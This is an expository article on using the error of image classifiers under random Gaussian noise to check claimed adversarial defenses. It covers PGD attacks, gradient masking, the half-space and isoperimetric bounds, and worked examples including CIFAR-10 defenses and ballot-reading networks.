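# Error Under Random Noise as a Check on Claimed Adversarial Defenses

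## Adversarial examples, noisy images and defenses that only seemed to work

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "ship". Most are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from labeled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs, but heavy random noise, like the grain of a photograph taken in the dark, makes them err far more often than people do. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier err, but so slightly that a person sees no difference.

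By 2019 researchers had published hundreds of papers on defenses against adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) reported that others had quickly refuted most of them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) proposed the noise test, a check on such defenses that takes little compute. The test adds large random noise to test images and compares the error of the defended classifier with that of the undefended one. If the defense does not sharply lower the error, the claim that it stops adversarial examples deserves distrust. The paper argued that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two manifestations of the same phenomenon.

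### One picture as 3,072 numbers

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of color photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the classifier receives a list x of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. An altered picture is x plus a perturbation, which is another list of 3,072 numbers.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation with the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers by 0.031, about eight of the 256 brightness steps in which a computer stores a color value. The ℓ∞ norm is then 0.031 and the ℓ2 norm is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. If the attacker instead shifts only one number by 0.5, both norms are 0.5, so this perturbation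 is much smaller than the first by ℓ2 but about sixteen times larger by ℓ∞. A claim of protection therefore means little unless it specifies the norm and the limit on the perturbation's size, usually written ε.

The error set, E, is the set of all inputs that the classifier mislabels. To apply this definition to altered images, Ford and colleagues explicitly assume that an altered image keeps the correct label of the original. The adversarial distance of x is the distance from x to the nearest point of E, which is zero if the classifier mislabels x itself. Adversarial robustness at ε is the share of test images whose adversarial distance exceeds ε. The noise error rate, μ, is the probability that x falls in E after random noise is added. Unlike adversarial distance, which depends only on the nearest point of E, μ depends on how much of the space around x the set fills.

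Gaussian noise of level σ adds an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each of the 3,072 numbers. The square of each draw averages σ², so the squares add up to about 3,072σ², and the perturbation's length is about σ√n, with n = 3,072. At σ = 0.1 the length is about 5.54. It varies little from draw to draw because it combines so many independent terms. Nearly every noised copy at this level lies between 5.3 and 5.8 from x.

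Adversarial examples lie close to the original image. Ford and colleagues added noise at σ = 0.04, which has a typical length of 2.22, to one CIFAR-10 test image, and the classifier mislabeled 0.21% of the noised copies as "frog". A deliberate search found an error at a distance of 0.159, one fourteenth as far away. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) treats it as a paradox that classifiers withstand random perturbations several times larger than the crafted ones that fool them. The paradox mostly disappears in high dimensions, where a short formula for a flat boundary converts μ, the error rate under noise, into adversarial distance.

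### How an attack searches, and what its failure proves

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate how to change a picture instead of guessing. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the right label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per color value, each giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The simplest attack computes the gradient once and shifts every color value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

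Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does the same thing in many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With y for the correct label, L for the loss and α for the step size, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) ).

The search begins at a random point within ε of the original picture. Each step computes the gradient there and moves every color value up or down by α, depending on the sign of its gradient entry. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from its original value in the picture back within that limit. Ford and colleagues ran 100 steps of size ε/25, enough to cross the permitted range and back. If the model mislabels the final picture, the attacker has an adversarial example.

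If an attack finds an error at distance 0.159, the adversarial distance is at most 0.159. But an error may exist within the limit even when the attack finds none, because the search follows the local slope of the loss and can stop at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere. To test how much this matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where PGD does not reach them.

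That conjecture is plausible when a network's gradients help locate its errors, but it offers no reassurance when they don't.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes the gradients useless to an attack but leaves the misclassified inputs where they were. PGD then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, so the measured accuracy under attack is high even though the distance to the nearest adversarial example has not changed. The attack's output does not distinguish this case from real robustness.

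*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defense's design can cause obfuscated gradients, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still covers these three.

Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, usually because the defense contains a step that cannot be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.69. The encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so a plain gradient attack has no direction to follow.

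Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image. One such defense randomly resizes the image and pads it with a random border. An attacker who computes the gradient for one set of random choices learns how to fool the classifier under those choices, but the defense makes new ones the next time it classifies an image.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Before classifying an image, PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network trained to judge how probable an image is, to change the image piece by piece into a similar but more probable one. In effect, the gradient has to pass back through an extremely deep network, so it shrinks toward zero or becomes extremely large.

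Athalye and colleagues worked around each of these obstacles. When a step in the defense shattered the gradient, they ran the defense exactly as designed in the forward direction and replaced that step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. If the step returns roughly the picture it received, the gradient can be computed as if the step were not there. When the defense was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws; ten were enough for a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. When the defense ran a long computation, they either searched over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient no longer had to pass through the loop, or used the smooth approximation again. All of these are adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the particular defense.

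### Seven defenses out of nine

Athalye and colleagues then examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They left out two defenses that came with proofs and one that covered only attackers without full access to the network, which left nine that were claimed to be robust against attackers with full access. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, within the perturbation limits set in the original papers.

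| Defense | What it does | Kind of masking | Images | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns color values into rows of ones and zeros | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | crop, compress or rebuild the picture | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs by their distance to neighbors | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
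| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random parts of the network | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes size and border at random | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the picture to a more probable neighbor | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the picture with a generative network's closest output | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

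MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs at much higher resolution. The perturbation limit was 0.031 in ℓ∞ for every defense except the input transformations and Defense-GAN, which had ℓ2 limits.

PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. Random resizing and padding had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under its designers' own strongest attack, but a broader attack, which they had dismissed as computationally impossible, reduced it to 0%. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training (training on worst-case perturbed images) fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

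The case of thermometer encoding also shows that the errors were there from the start. Its designers' direct attack left the accuracy of the combined defense at 80%, but adversarial examples made against a separate network cut it to 67%. An attacker who knows less about a defense should never do better than one who knows more, so when this happens, the direct attack is broken.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of two defenses below what their papers claimed. One was adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practiced it. The other was a variant whose paper claimed much less, about 16% at half the perturbation limit. The survey covers one conference in one year, so seven in nine is not an estimate for defenses in general, but the papers had passed expert review, and their authors had tried to attack their own work.

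One of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed is easily confused with the noise test. If 100,000 or more random points within the attacker's limit ε of an image include an error that the gradient attack missed, the attack has failed. The noise test uses noise far outside that limit, with a length of 5.54 compared with 1.7 for the ℓ∞ example above, and its result depends on comparing the defended classifier with the undefended one.

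### The proposal of 2019

In the abstract of their January 2019 preprint, Ford, Carlini and colleagues recommend that people who develop defenses consider evaluating them on "benchmarks such as Imagenet-C". That benchmark, introduced by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measures error on images altered by fifteen common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts. In their conclusion, Ford and colleagues say more strongly that readers should be highly skeptical of a defense that improves robustness to small perturbations but not to these corruptions. The defenses they had tested under noise, all of which had already been broken, showed no improvement.

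The same four authors published another version later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with the first two names swapped and a narrower recommendation. The abstract of *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, 2019) ends by recommending "test error in noisy image distributions" as a computationally tractable metric for defenses.

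The narrower wording is better for catching false claims. Adversarial training, the one defense the authors regarded as independently confirmed, raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark from 76.3% to 80.9%, but lowered accuracy from about 85% to 55% on images with the most severe loss of contrast. Someone who judged it by contrast or fog would have rejected a defense that works. The theory linking adversarial distance to random error also applies to Gaussian noise, not fog.

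The practical reason for the proposal was that noise error is easy to measure. Computing the exact adversarial distance is NP-hard for each test image, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. To measure the noise error, one adds noise to the test images, runs the classifier and counts the wrong labels. With one noised copy of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a measured error near 22% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The count also uses only the output labels, so ruining the gradients doesn't affect the measurement.

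Testing on random noise can't replace attacks because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. An attacker needs only one such input. A low error count in noise is therefore evidence about adversarial robustness only when combined with an argument about the shape of the error set.

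## Why a robust classifier should make fewer errors in noise

The noise test draws its conclusion in four steps:

1. If a defense makes a classifier robust, the error set lies farther from the test images than it did before.
2. If the error set lies farther away, far fewer noised copies of those images fall in it.
3. With this defense, about as many noised copies fall in the error set as before.
4. So the error set has not moved, and the attack that found no errors simply missed them.

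The argument is valid. Step 1 follows from the definition of adversarial robustness and step 3 is a measurement, so anyone who still claims that a defense works after it fails the test has to dispute step 2, which infers noise error from distance. Whether that inference holds depends on the shape of the error set. It is exact for a flat boundary and roughly right for most networks that researchers have measured. For an arbitrary shape it can fail, although a weaker version can be proved.

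### A flat boundary

In the half-space model, the error set near an image x is everything beyond a flat boundary at ℓ2 distance d. Let w be the unit vector pointing from x straight toward the boundary. A noised copy of x is x + σg, where g is standard Gaussian noise.

Movement parallel to the boundary never brings a copy any closer to it, so only the part of the noise that runs along w matters. That part is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is a single Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. The copy lands in the error set exactly when this one number exceeds d. With Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below t, the noise error rate is

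μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. It is negative when μ is below one half, which is why there is a minus sign.

For example, the noise might have σ = 0.1, with color values running from 0 to 1, and the error rate might be 1%. One percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so d, the distance to the nearest error, is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noisy copies lie about 5.54 from the image, 24 times as far as the nearest error.

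The number of dimensions, n, does not appear in the formula and affects only the length of the noise, σ√n. Ford and colleagues compare an image of three numbers with one of 3,072. At σ = 0.1, noise on the smaller image has a typical length of 0.17, so it usually stops short of a boundary 0.23 away. Noise on the larger image has a typical length of 5.54, but almost all of the extra length runs parallel to the boundary. A classifier can therefore be correct under 99 of 100 random perturbations of length 5.54 and still be wrong under a chosen one of length 0.23.

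The formula also explains why the noise test requires a sharp drop in error, not just any drop. If a defense doubled the distance in the example from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would fall from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million.

### Distances measured on real networks

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so the formula has to be tested on real networks. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network mislabels 1% of noised copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the measured distance was close to the predicted one.

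The distances in this comparison are upper limits, as with any attack, and the search stopped at distance 1. Neither limitation matters much here, because PGD works well on networks that don't mask their gradients and ordinary networks have errors well within distance 1.

The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line expected for a flat boundary. Adversarial training mostly increased the distance to the network's errors, while training on noise mostly increased the noise level the network could tolerate. Adversarial training did lower noise error, but by less than its distance would imply if the boundary were flat.

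The agreement can be rough for individual pictures. For the "frog" picture from the previous section, the formula gives a distance of 0.115, and PGD found an error at 0.159. (Ford and colleagues print a prediction of 0.081, which fits an error rate of 2.1% and not the 0.21% they report, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.) For an ImageNet picture of a panda at σ = 0.08, the network labeled 0.1% of noised copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.25, and PGD found a "miniature poodle" error at 0.189.

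When the attack could aim for any wrong label on the panda picture, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noised copies on its far side. So either the network very often classified the noisy panda as an indri, or the indri region is a small pocket that noise rarely hits. The noise test counts every wrong label because counting only one kind of error could miss a nearer error of another kind.

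The idea that random and worst-case errors are related is older than the noise test. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the distance to an error in a random direction is about √n times the adversarial distance if the boundary is nearly flat. This condition is strict, because for a single random direction and images of CIFAR-10's size, a ball with a radius at least 15,000 times the adversarial distance must fit against the boundary on each side. The paper did not try to measure the boundary's curvature, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

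The experiments are better evidence than the proof. They measured the distance to the nearest error within random subspaces that had as few as a hundredth of all the dimensions. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error in a subspace of that size should be √100, or ten, times as far away as the nearest error overall. The average over 1,000 images was between 10.4 and 11 times as far for each of four networks.

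Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, used a milder condition, which requires the boundary near an image to stay between two parallel planes out to the distance the noise reaches. The boundary can be jagged between those planes. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and reused it to predict how much random noise makes VGG-19, an ImageNet network, err 1.5% of the time. The prediction closely matched the measurement on 200 images.

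I think this is good evidence about ordinary networks but weaker evidence about a newly proposed defense, because the defense may have changed the shape of the boundary as well as its distance. Only the comparison by Ford and colleagues included networks with any defensive training.

### A bound that holds for any shape

Part of the argument holds without assuming flatness. An earlier form of it appears in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which uses an artificial task designed so that everything could be calculated. The data are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 inside another of radius 1.3, and the classifier must decide which sphere a point lies on.

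One of the networks made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 such points was 1.25 apart. A simpler network, trained on a million points, had an estimated error rate of about 1 in 10²⁰ but still had adversarial examples.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on this task, any classifier's error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. For a given error rate, that distance is largest when all the errors form a cap, the piece that a single flat cut removes from a sphere. Their trained networks came near this limit.

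Ford and colleagues extended the idea to images using the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. In its oldest form, the isoperimetric inequality is the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability. Of all sets that contain a given share μ of the noised copies of an image, a half-space gains the fewest copies when widened by ε in every direction.

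In symbols, if E catches a share μ of the noised copies at noise level σ, then the share of copies within ε of E is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ ).

Let ε be the median distance from a noised copy to the nearest error. Half of the copies lie within this distance of an error, so the expression above is at most one half, and the argument of the outer Φ is at most zero. Hence the median distance is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the half-space formula again, but here it bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy image instead of from the clean one.

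For the noise test the useful form is the reverse. If at least half of the noised copies have no error within ε, then

μ ≤ Φ(−ε/σ).

The upper limit on the noise error rate falls as more of the noisy copies have no error within ε. At ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.4, the limit is 23% if three in ten copies have no error within ε, 10.6% if half have none, and 0.6% if nine in ten have none.

We can therefore use the error rate in noise to prove that an attack has failed. Suppose a defended classifier errs on 20% of the noised copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Then at least half of all the noised copies lie within 0.084 of an error, whatever the defense does and however its boundary is shaped. If an attack on the same copies finds no error within 0.5 of most of them, it has missed errors that exist.

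Ford and colleagues also ran this comparison on real networks. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked each copy with 200 steps of PGD, and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, including the adversarially trained one, this distance was already close to the limit set by the network's error rate in noise. Such a network's errors can't be much farther from noisy images unless it makes fewer errors in noise, and adversarial training did raise the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time.

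### Why the noise must be large

The table lists the highest noise error rate that the bound allows when at least half of the noised copies have no error within ε. The half-space model predicts the same rates for a clean image at distance ε from the boundary.

| Noise level σ | Typical noise length, CIFAR-10 | Limit for ε = 0.2 | Limit for ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.3% | 0.00003% |
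| 0.2 | 11.1 | 15.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 22.2 | 30.9% | 10.6% |
| 0.8 | 44.3 | 40.1% | 26.6% |

At σ = 0.1, a classifier with no errors within 0.5 of an image should misclassify at most about 3 in 10 million noised copies of it. Testing 1,000 copies is not enough to check this limit. A classifier with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would exceed it about 350 times over, yet would make no errors in about nine out of ten such tests. At σ = 0.4 the limit is 10.6%, and 1,000 copies are enough to measure a rate of that size to within about one percentage point.

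Small noise can still reveal a very weak classifier. If the undefended network has errors at distance 0.2, its 2.3% error rate at σ = 0.1 is easy to measure, and a defense that doesn't reduce that rate has clearly failed. But when both classifiers make almost no errors, small noise can't distinguish a strong defense from a mediocre one.

The noise can also be too heavy for the check to be useful. In the table, the columns for 0.2 and 0.5 differ by a factor of three at σ = 0.4 but only by a factor of 1.5 at σ = 0.8. Very heavy noise also undermines the assumption that a noised copy keeps the original's label, because at some point nobody can tell what the picture shows.

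Larger images stay recognizable under more noise. Ford and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on noisy images and tested them at the same noise level. At σ = 0.4, such a network correctly classified 65% of the noisy test images and 74% of the clean ones, so most of the noisy images were still recognizable. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was already down to 62% at σ = 0.25.

Under the bound, a robust ImageNet classifier needs a very low error rate in noise. A change of ℓ2 length 5 to an ImageNet picture is almost invisible, so a defense might well aim to withstand it. Ford and colleagues calculate that at σ = 0.6, the nearest error can be more than 5 away only if the error rate in noise is below 1 in 10¹⁵. Their own network trained at that noise level was wrong on about 40% of noisy test images.

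### One image at a time

The half-space formula and the bound describe the noise around a single image. The noise test normally reports one average for a whole test set, which can hide what happens to individual images.

Suppose the average error rate at σ = 0.1 is 1%. If the classifier errs on 1% of the noised copies of every image, then at least half of each image's copies lie within 0.23 of an error. But the average is also 1% if the classifier errs on every copy of one image in a hundred and on no copies of the other 99, and then the error rate puts no limit on how far copies of those 99 are from an error.

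Ford and colleagues computed a separate error rate for each CIFAR-10 test image, using networks they had trained on noise, and found that the errors did not come from just a few images. For the network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. For each of those images, half of the noised copies lie within 0.31 of an error.

A claim about average robustness also permits a high error rate in noise. Suppose a paper claims 50% adversarial robustness at ε = 0.5 and, generously, that the same protection covers the noised copies of those images. At σ = 0.4 the classifier may then err on up to 10.6% of the copies of the protected half and on every copy of the other half, which the claim does not cover. Its average error could therefore reach 55% without contradicting the claim. In practice the test's power comes from comparing the defended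 classifier with the undefended one, which assumes that their error sets have similar shapes.

### From noisy images back to clean ones

Defenses make claims about clean images, but the theorem concerns noisy ones, and its distance bound can fail for the clean image even when the error set is simple. Suppose the error rate is again 1% at σ = 0.1, but the errors are split between two half-spaces on opposite sides of the image, each containing 0.5% of the noised copies. The clean image is 0.26 from the nearest error, farther than the 0.23 that the formula gives for a single boundary. The median noised copy is 0.19 from an error, which is below 0.23, as the theorem requires. Splitting the errors moves them farther from the clean image but closer to the typical noised copy.

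In an extreme case, the noise test fails. Imagine a classifier that is right about everything within 0.5 of an image and wrong about everything beyond. Its adversarial distance at that image is 0.5, three times the distance at which PGD found the error in the frog example. But noised copies at σ = 0.1 lie more than 5 from the image, so the classifier gets practically all of them wrong. The theorem still holds, because the median distance from the noised copies to an error is zero, but it doesn't limit how far the clean image is from an error. The clean image sits in the one small region where the classifier is right.

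The opposite failure takes a little more construction. Start with a half-space at distance 0.1 from the image. At σ = 0.1 it catches 15.9% of the noised copies. Now choose three more directions, at right angles to each other and to w, and keep only those errors whose position along each of the three is within 0.0126 of the image's own. Each of these restrictions is a thin slab, centered on the image, that holds 10% of the noised copies. The parts of the noise along the four directions are independent, so the shares multiply:

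0.159 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00016, or 0.016%.

The half-space formula would convert this error rate into a distance of 0.36, but the adversarial distance is still 0.1, because the point at that distance straight toward the boundary lies in all three slabs and is still an error. A defense that changed the error set in this way would cut noise error a thousandfold without increasing the adversarial distance. Each further slab would cut noise error tenfold again, and there are thousands of directions to choose from. A low error rate in noise therefore doesn't guarantee any particular distance from the clean image to the nearest error. The exception is a classifier that votes over many noised copies of its input, as in randomized smoothing, for which −σΦ⁻¹(μ) becomes a guaranteed radius.

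Something like the slab example happens in practice. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026) describes a 2021 result in which training with random perturbations made networks more reliable under such perturbations but left their robustness to worst-case ones near zero.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks and found that adversarial training usually lowers error under random perturbations as well, but "not vice versa". This supports the noise test only indirectly, because their random perturbations stay within a small distance of the image, while the test uses perturbations many times longer.

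In the ball example, the error set surrounds the image on all sides at the same distance, but the boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues and Ford and colleagues plotted look nearly flat close to the image. The boundary of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network curves slightly toward the ball shape, and that of an adversarially trained MNIST network is so far from flat that the network does worse in noise than an ordinary one. The link between distance and noise error is therefore a regularity that researchers have observed in image networks, with at least one known exception. If a defense fails the noise test, its designers can still argue that their network is another exception, but they then need to explain what its error set looks like and why.

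Ford and colleagues also argue, without relying on geometry, that an attacker who can alter a picture can usually add noise to it, so a classifier that fails on noisy pictures is already insecure. This is a fair point about security, but it doesn't show that a defense fails to work as claimed, because a claim of robustness to perturbations of length 0.5 doesn't cover perturbations of length 5.54.

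### What an ℓ∞ claim implies

All the distances so far are ℓ2 distances, but most of the defenses in the previous section claimed protection in ℓ∞, typically at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. We have to convert such a claim to ℓ2 before we can derive an expected noise error from it.

The conversion is exact for a flat boundary. Let f(x) be a linear score whose sign decides the label, and let w now be its full list of weights, one for each color value. If an attacker shifts every color value by ε in the direction that moves the score toward zero, the score changes by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is therefore |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, as Franceschi and colleagues show. The ℓ2 distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. So the ℓ2 distance equals the ℓ∞ distance times ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which ranges from 1 to √n.

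If the score depends on a single color value, the ratio of ℓ2 to ℓ∞ distance is 1, so an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 is an ℓ2 distance of 0.03. If it depends equally on all 3,072 values, the ratio is 55.4 and the ℓ2 distance is 1.74. For a boundary with a randomly chosen direction, the ratio is close to √(2n/π) and the ℓ2 distance is about 1.39.

At σ = 0.4, the half-space formula gives an error rate of 47% for the single-value boundary, 0.03% for the random one, and about 7 in a million for the one that uses all values equally. A defense could thus be exactly as robust in ℓ∞ as claimed, with a flat boundary, and still make more errors in noise than an undefended network whose nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.16, for which the formula gives 34%.

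Image networks combine many pixels, so the extreme single-value case is unlikely in practice and 1.39 is probably the better first guess, though it can be far off for a particular network. *Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automated robustness testing, examined ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Their robustness averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points below their ℓ∞ robustness, and in the worst norm it was 23.5 points below. Someone who applies the noise test to an ℓ∞ defense should therefore also attack the network with an ℓ2 limit and derive the expected noise error from the distance this attack finds.

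## Defenses that hide their gradients, and what noise shows about them

Masking a model's gradients stops an attack that follows them, but it can't affect how many noisy inputs the model mislabels, because counting those errors doesn't use gradients. The count would be the same if the defense returned random numbers in place of its gradients.

The noise error rate μ and the adversarial distance d both depend only on the error set, which depends only on the labels the classifier assigns. Two classifiers that give the same label to every possible picture have the same μ at every noise level and the same d, however different their gradients are. They also make the same mistakes when tested on the same noisy pictures. A defense that only masks gradients therefore can't lower the error in noise.

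Most real defenses also change some labels, often because they come with retraining. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. One of these networks correctly classified 71% of clean pictures, 88.5% of pictures altered by the single-step attack at 16/255, and none of the pictures altered by PGD. In networks like this, the loss rises steeply close to the picture and then falls, so a single large step ends where the loss is low. Retraining also changed this network's error set, so only measuring its error in noise could show whether it errs less there than an ordinary network.

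### A classifier with its scores multiplied by 1,000

The simplest case of masking needs no retraining. Suppose a linear classifier with two labels has the score f(x) = w · x + b, where w has length 1, and the classifier is right when the score is positive. A picture with a score of 0.233 lies 0.233 from the boundary, and at σ = 0.1 the classifier errs on 1% of its noised copies. If w points in a random direction, an attacker who shifts all 3,072 color values needs to shift each by only about 0.005, or 1.3 of the 256 brightness steps.

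Classifiers usually convert their scores to probabilities before computing the loss. With two labels, the probability of the wrong label is 1/(1 + eᶠ), which is 44% here. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is

−w / (1 + eᶠ).

This points straight at the boundary, and PGD follows it across.

Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no labels, because the signs of the scores stay the same. But the gradient becomes −1,000w / (1 + e²³³), whose length is about 10⁻⁹⁸. Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the search never leaves its starting point.

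The random start doesn't help the attack. Random shifts of up to 8/255 per color value change the score with a standard deviation of about 0.018, and crossing the boundary would take a change of 13 standard deviations. After 100 steps, PGD returns a picture that is still labeled correctly. If every test picture were like this one, the defense would appear perfectly robust under this attack.

| | Original scores | Scores × 1,000 |
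|---|---|---|
| Computed probability of the wrong label | 44% | 0 |
| Computed length of the gradient | 0.44 | 0 |
| PGD with ε = 8/255 | finds an error | finds none |
| ℓ2 distance to the nearest error | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Error rate in noise at σ = 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

If the PGD result for the scaled classifier were correct, the nearest error would be at least 1.39 away in ℓ2, and a tester would never see an error in noise at σ = 0.1. But one who draws 10,000 noised copies will see about 100 errors.

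An attacker who suspects the trick can get around it by following the gradient of the score instead of the gradient of the loss. The score's gradient is 1,000w, which has the same signs as w. The noise test gives the warning even if no one has guessed what went wrong.

Masking can also distort distance estimates made without an attack. The CLEVER score uses sampled gradients to estimate the smallest perturbation that fools a network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that the score isn't a true lower bound, and includes numerical difficulties as a form of masking.

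### Ballot readers whose gradients were exactly zero

Scores too large for the arithmetic to handle precisely can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect filled-in bubbles on paper ballots, to find out whether a dishonest printer could alter blank bubbles so that a scanner would count them as votes. None of the networks had a defense, but the standard attacks failed on several of them.

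Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on pictures of 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. When ResNet-20, a convolutional network with about 570,000 weights, had trained only on clear marks, its first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 pictures. A linear classifier trained on the same pictures had no zero gradients.

They traced the cause by hand on two similar marks, using a ResNet-20. The first mark's scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The ratio of their exponentials is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero, so the network's probabilities were exactly 1 and 0 and the gradient vanished. The second mark's scores were 18.5 and −18.1, giving a ratio of about 10⁻¹⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the gradient did not vanish.

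Their remedy was to attack the difference between the two scores. The table compares that attack with the one on the usual loss for two ResNet-20 networks, one trained only on clear marks and the other also trained on artificial marks near the border between filled and blank.

| Training pictures | Loss the attack used | Accuracy at 4/255 | At 16/255 | At 64/255 | At 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
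| Clear and borderline marks | usual | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and borderline marks | score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | usual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |

At 255/255 the attacker may replace the image with any other image, so any accuracy above zero means the attack has failed. In the first row, accuracy also rises as the allowed perturbation grows, which is impossible for an attack that works.

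The network in the last row also had vanished gradients, but the better attack found no errors within 8/255 and hardly any within 16/255. Vanished gradients show that an attack's result is worthless, but they don't show where the errors are.

Mahmood and colleagues found the fault by inspecting the gradients, but a rough calculation suggests that noise would have revealed it too, at least for the network trained on borderline marks. The ballot pictures have 2,000 gray values, so an error within 4/255 in ℓ∞ is at most 0.70 away in ℓ2. If the boundary is flat, the network should then misclassify at least 4% of noised copies at σ = 0.4. If the pictures that survived the first attack at 16/255 had really been safe, a flat boundary in a random direction would be about 2.2 away, and the error rate would be about 1 in 100 million. A thousand noised copies of one bubble would distinguish the two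 cases. This check uses only the half-space formula, because a network without a defense has no undefended version to compare it with.

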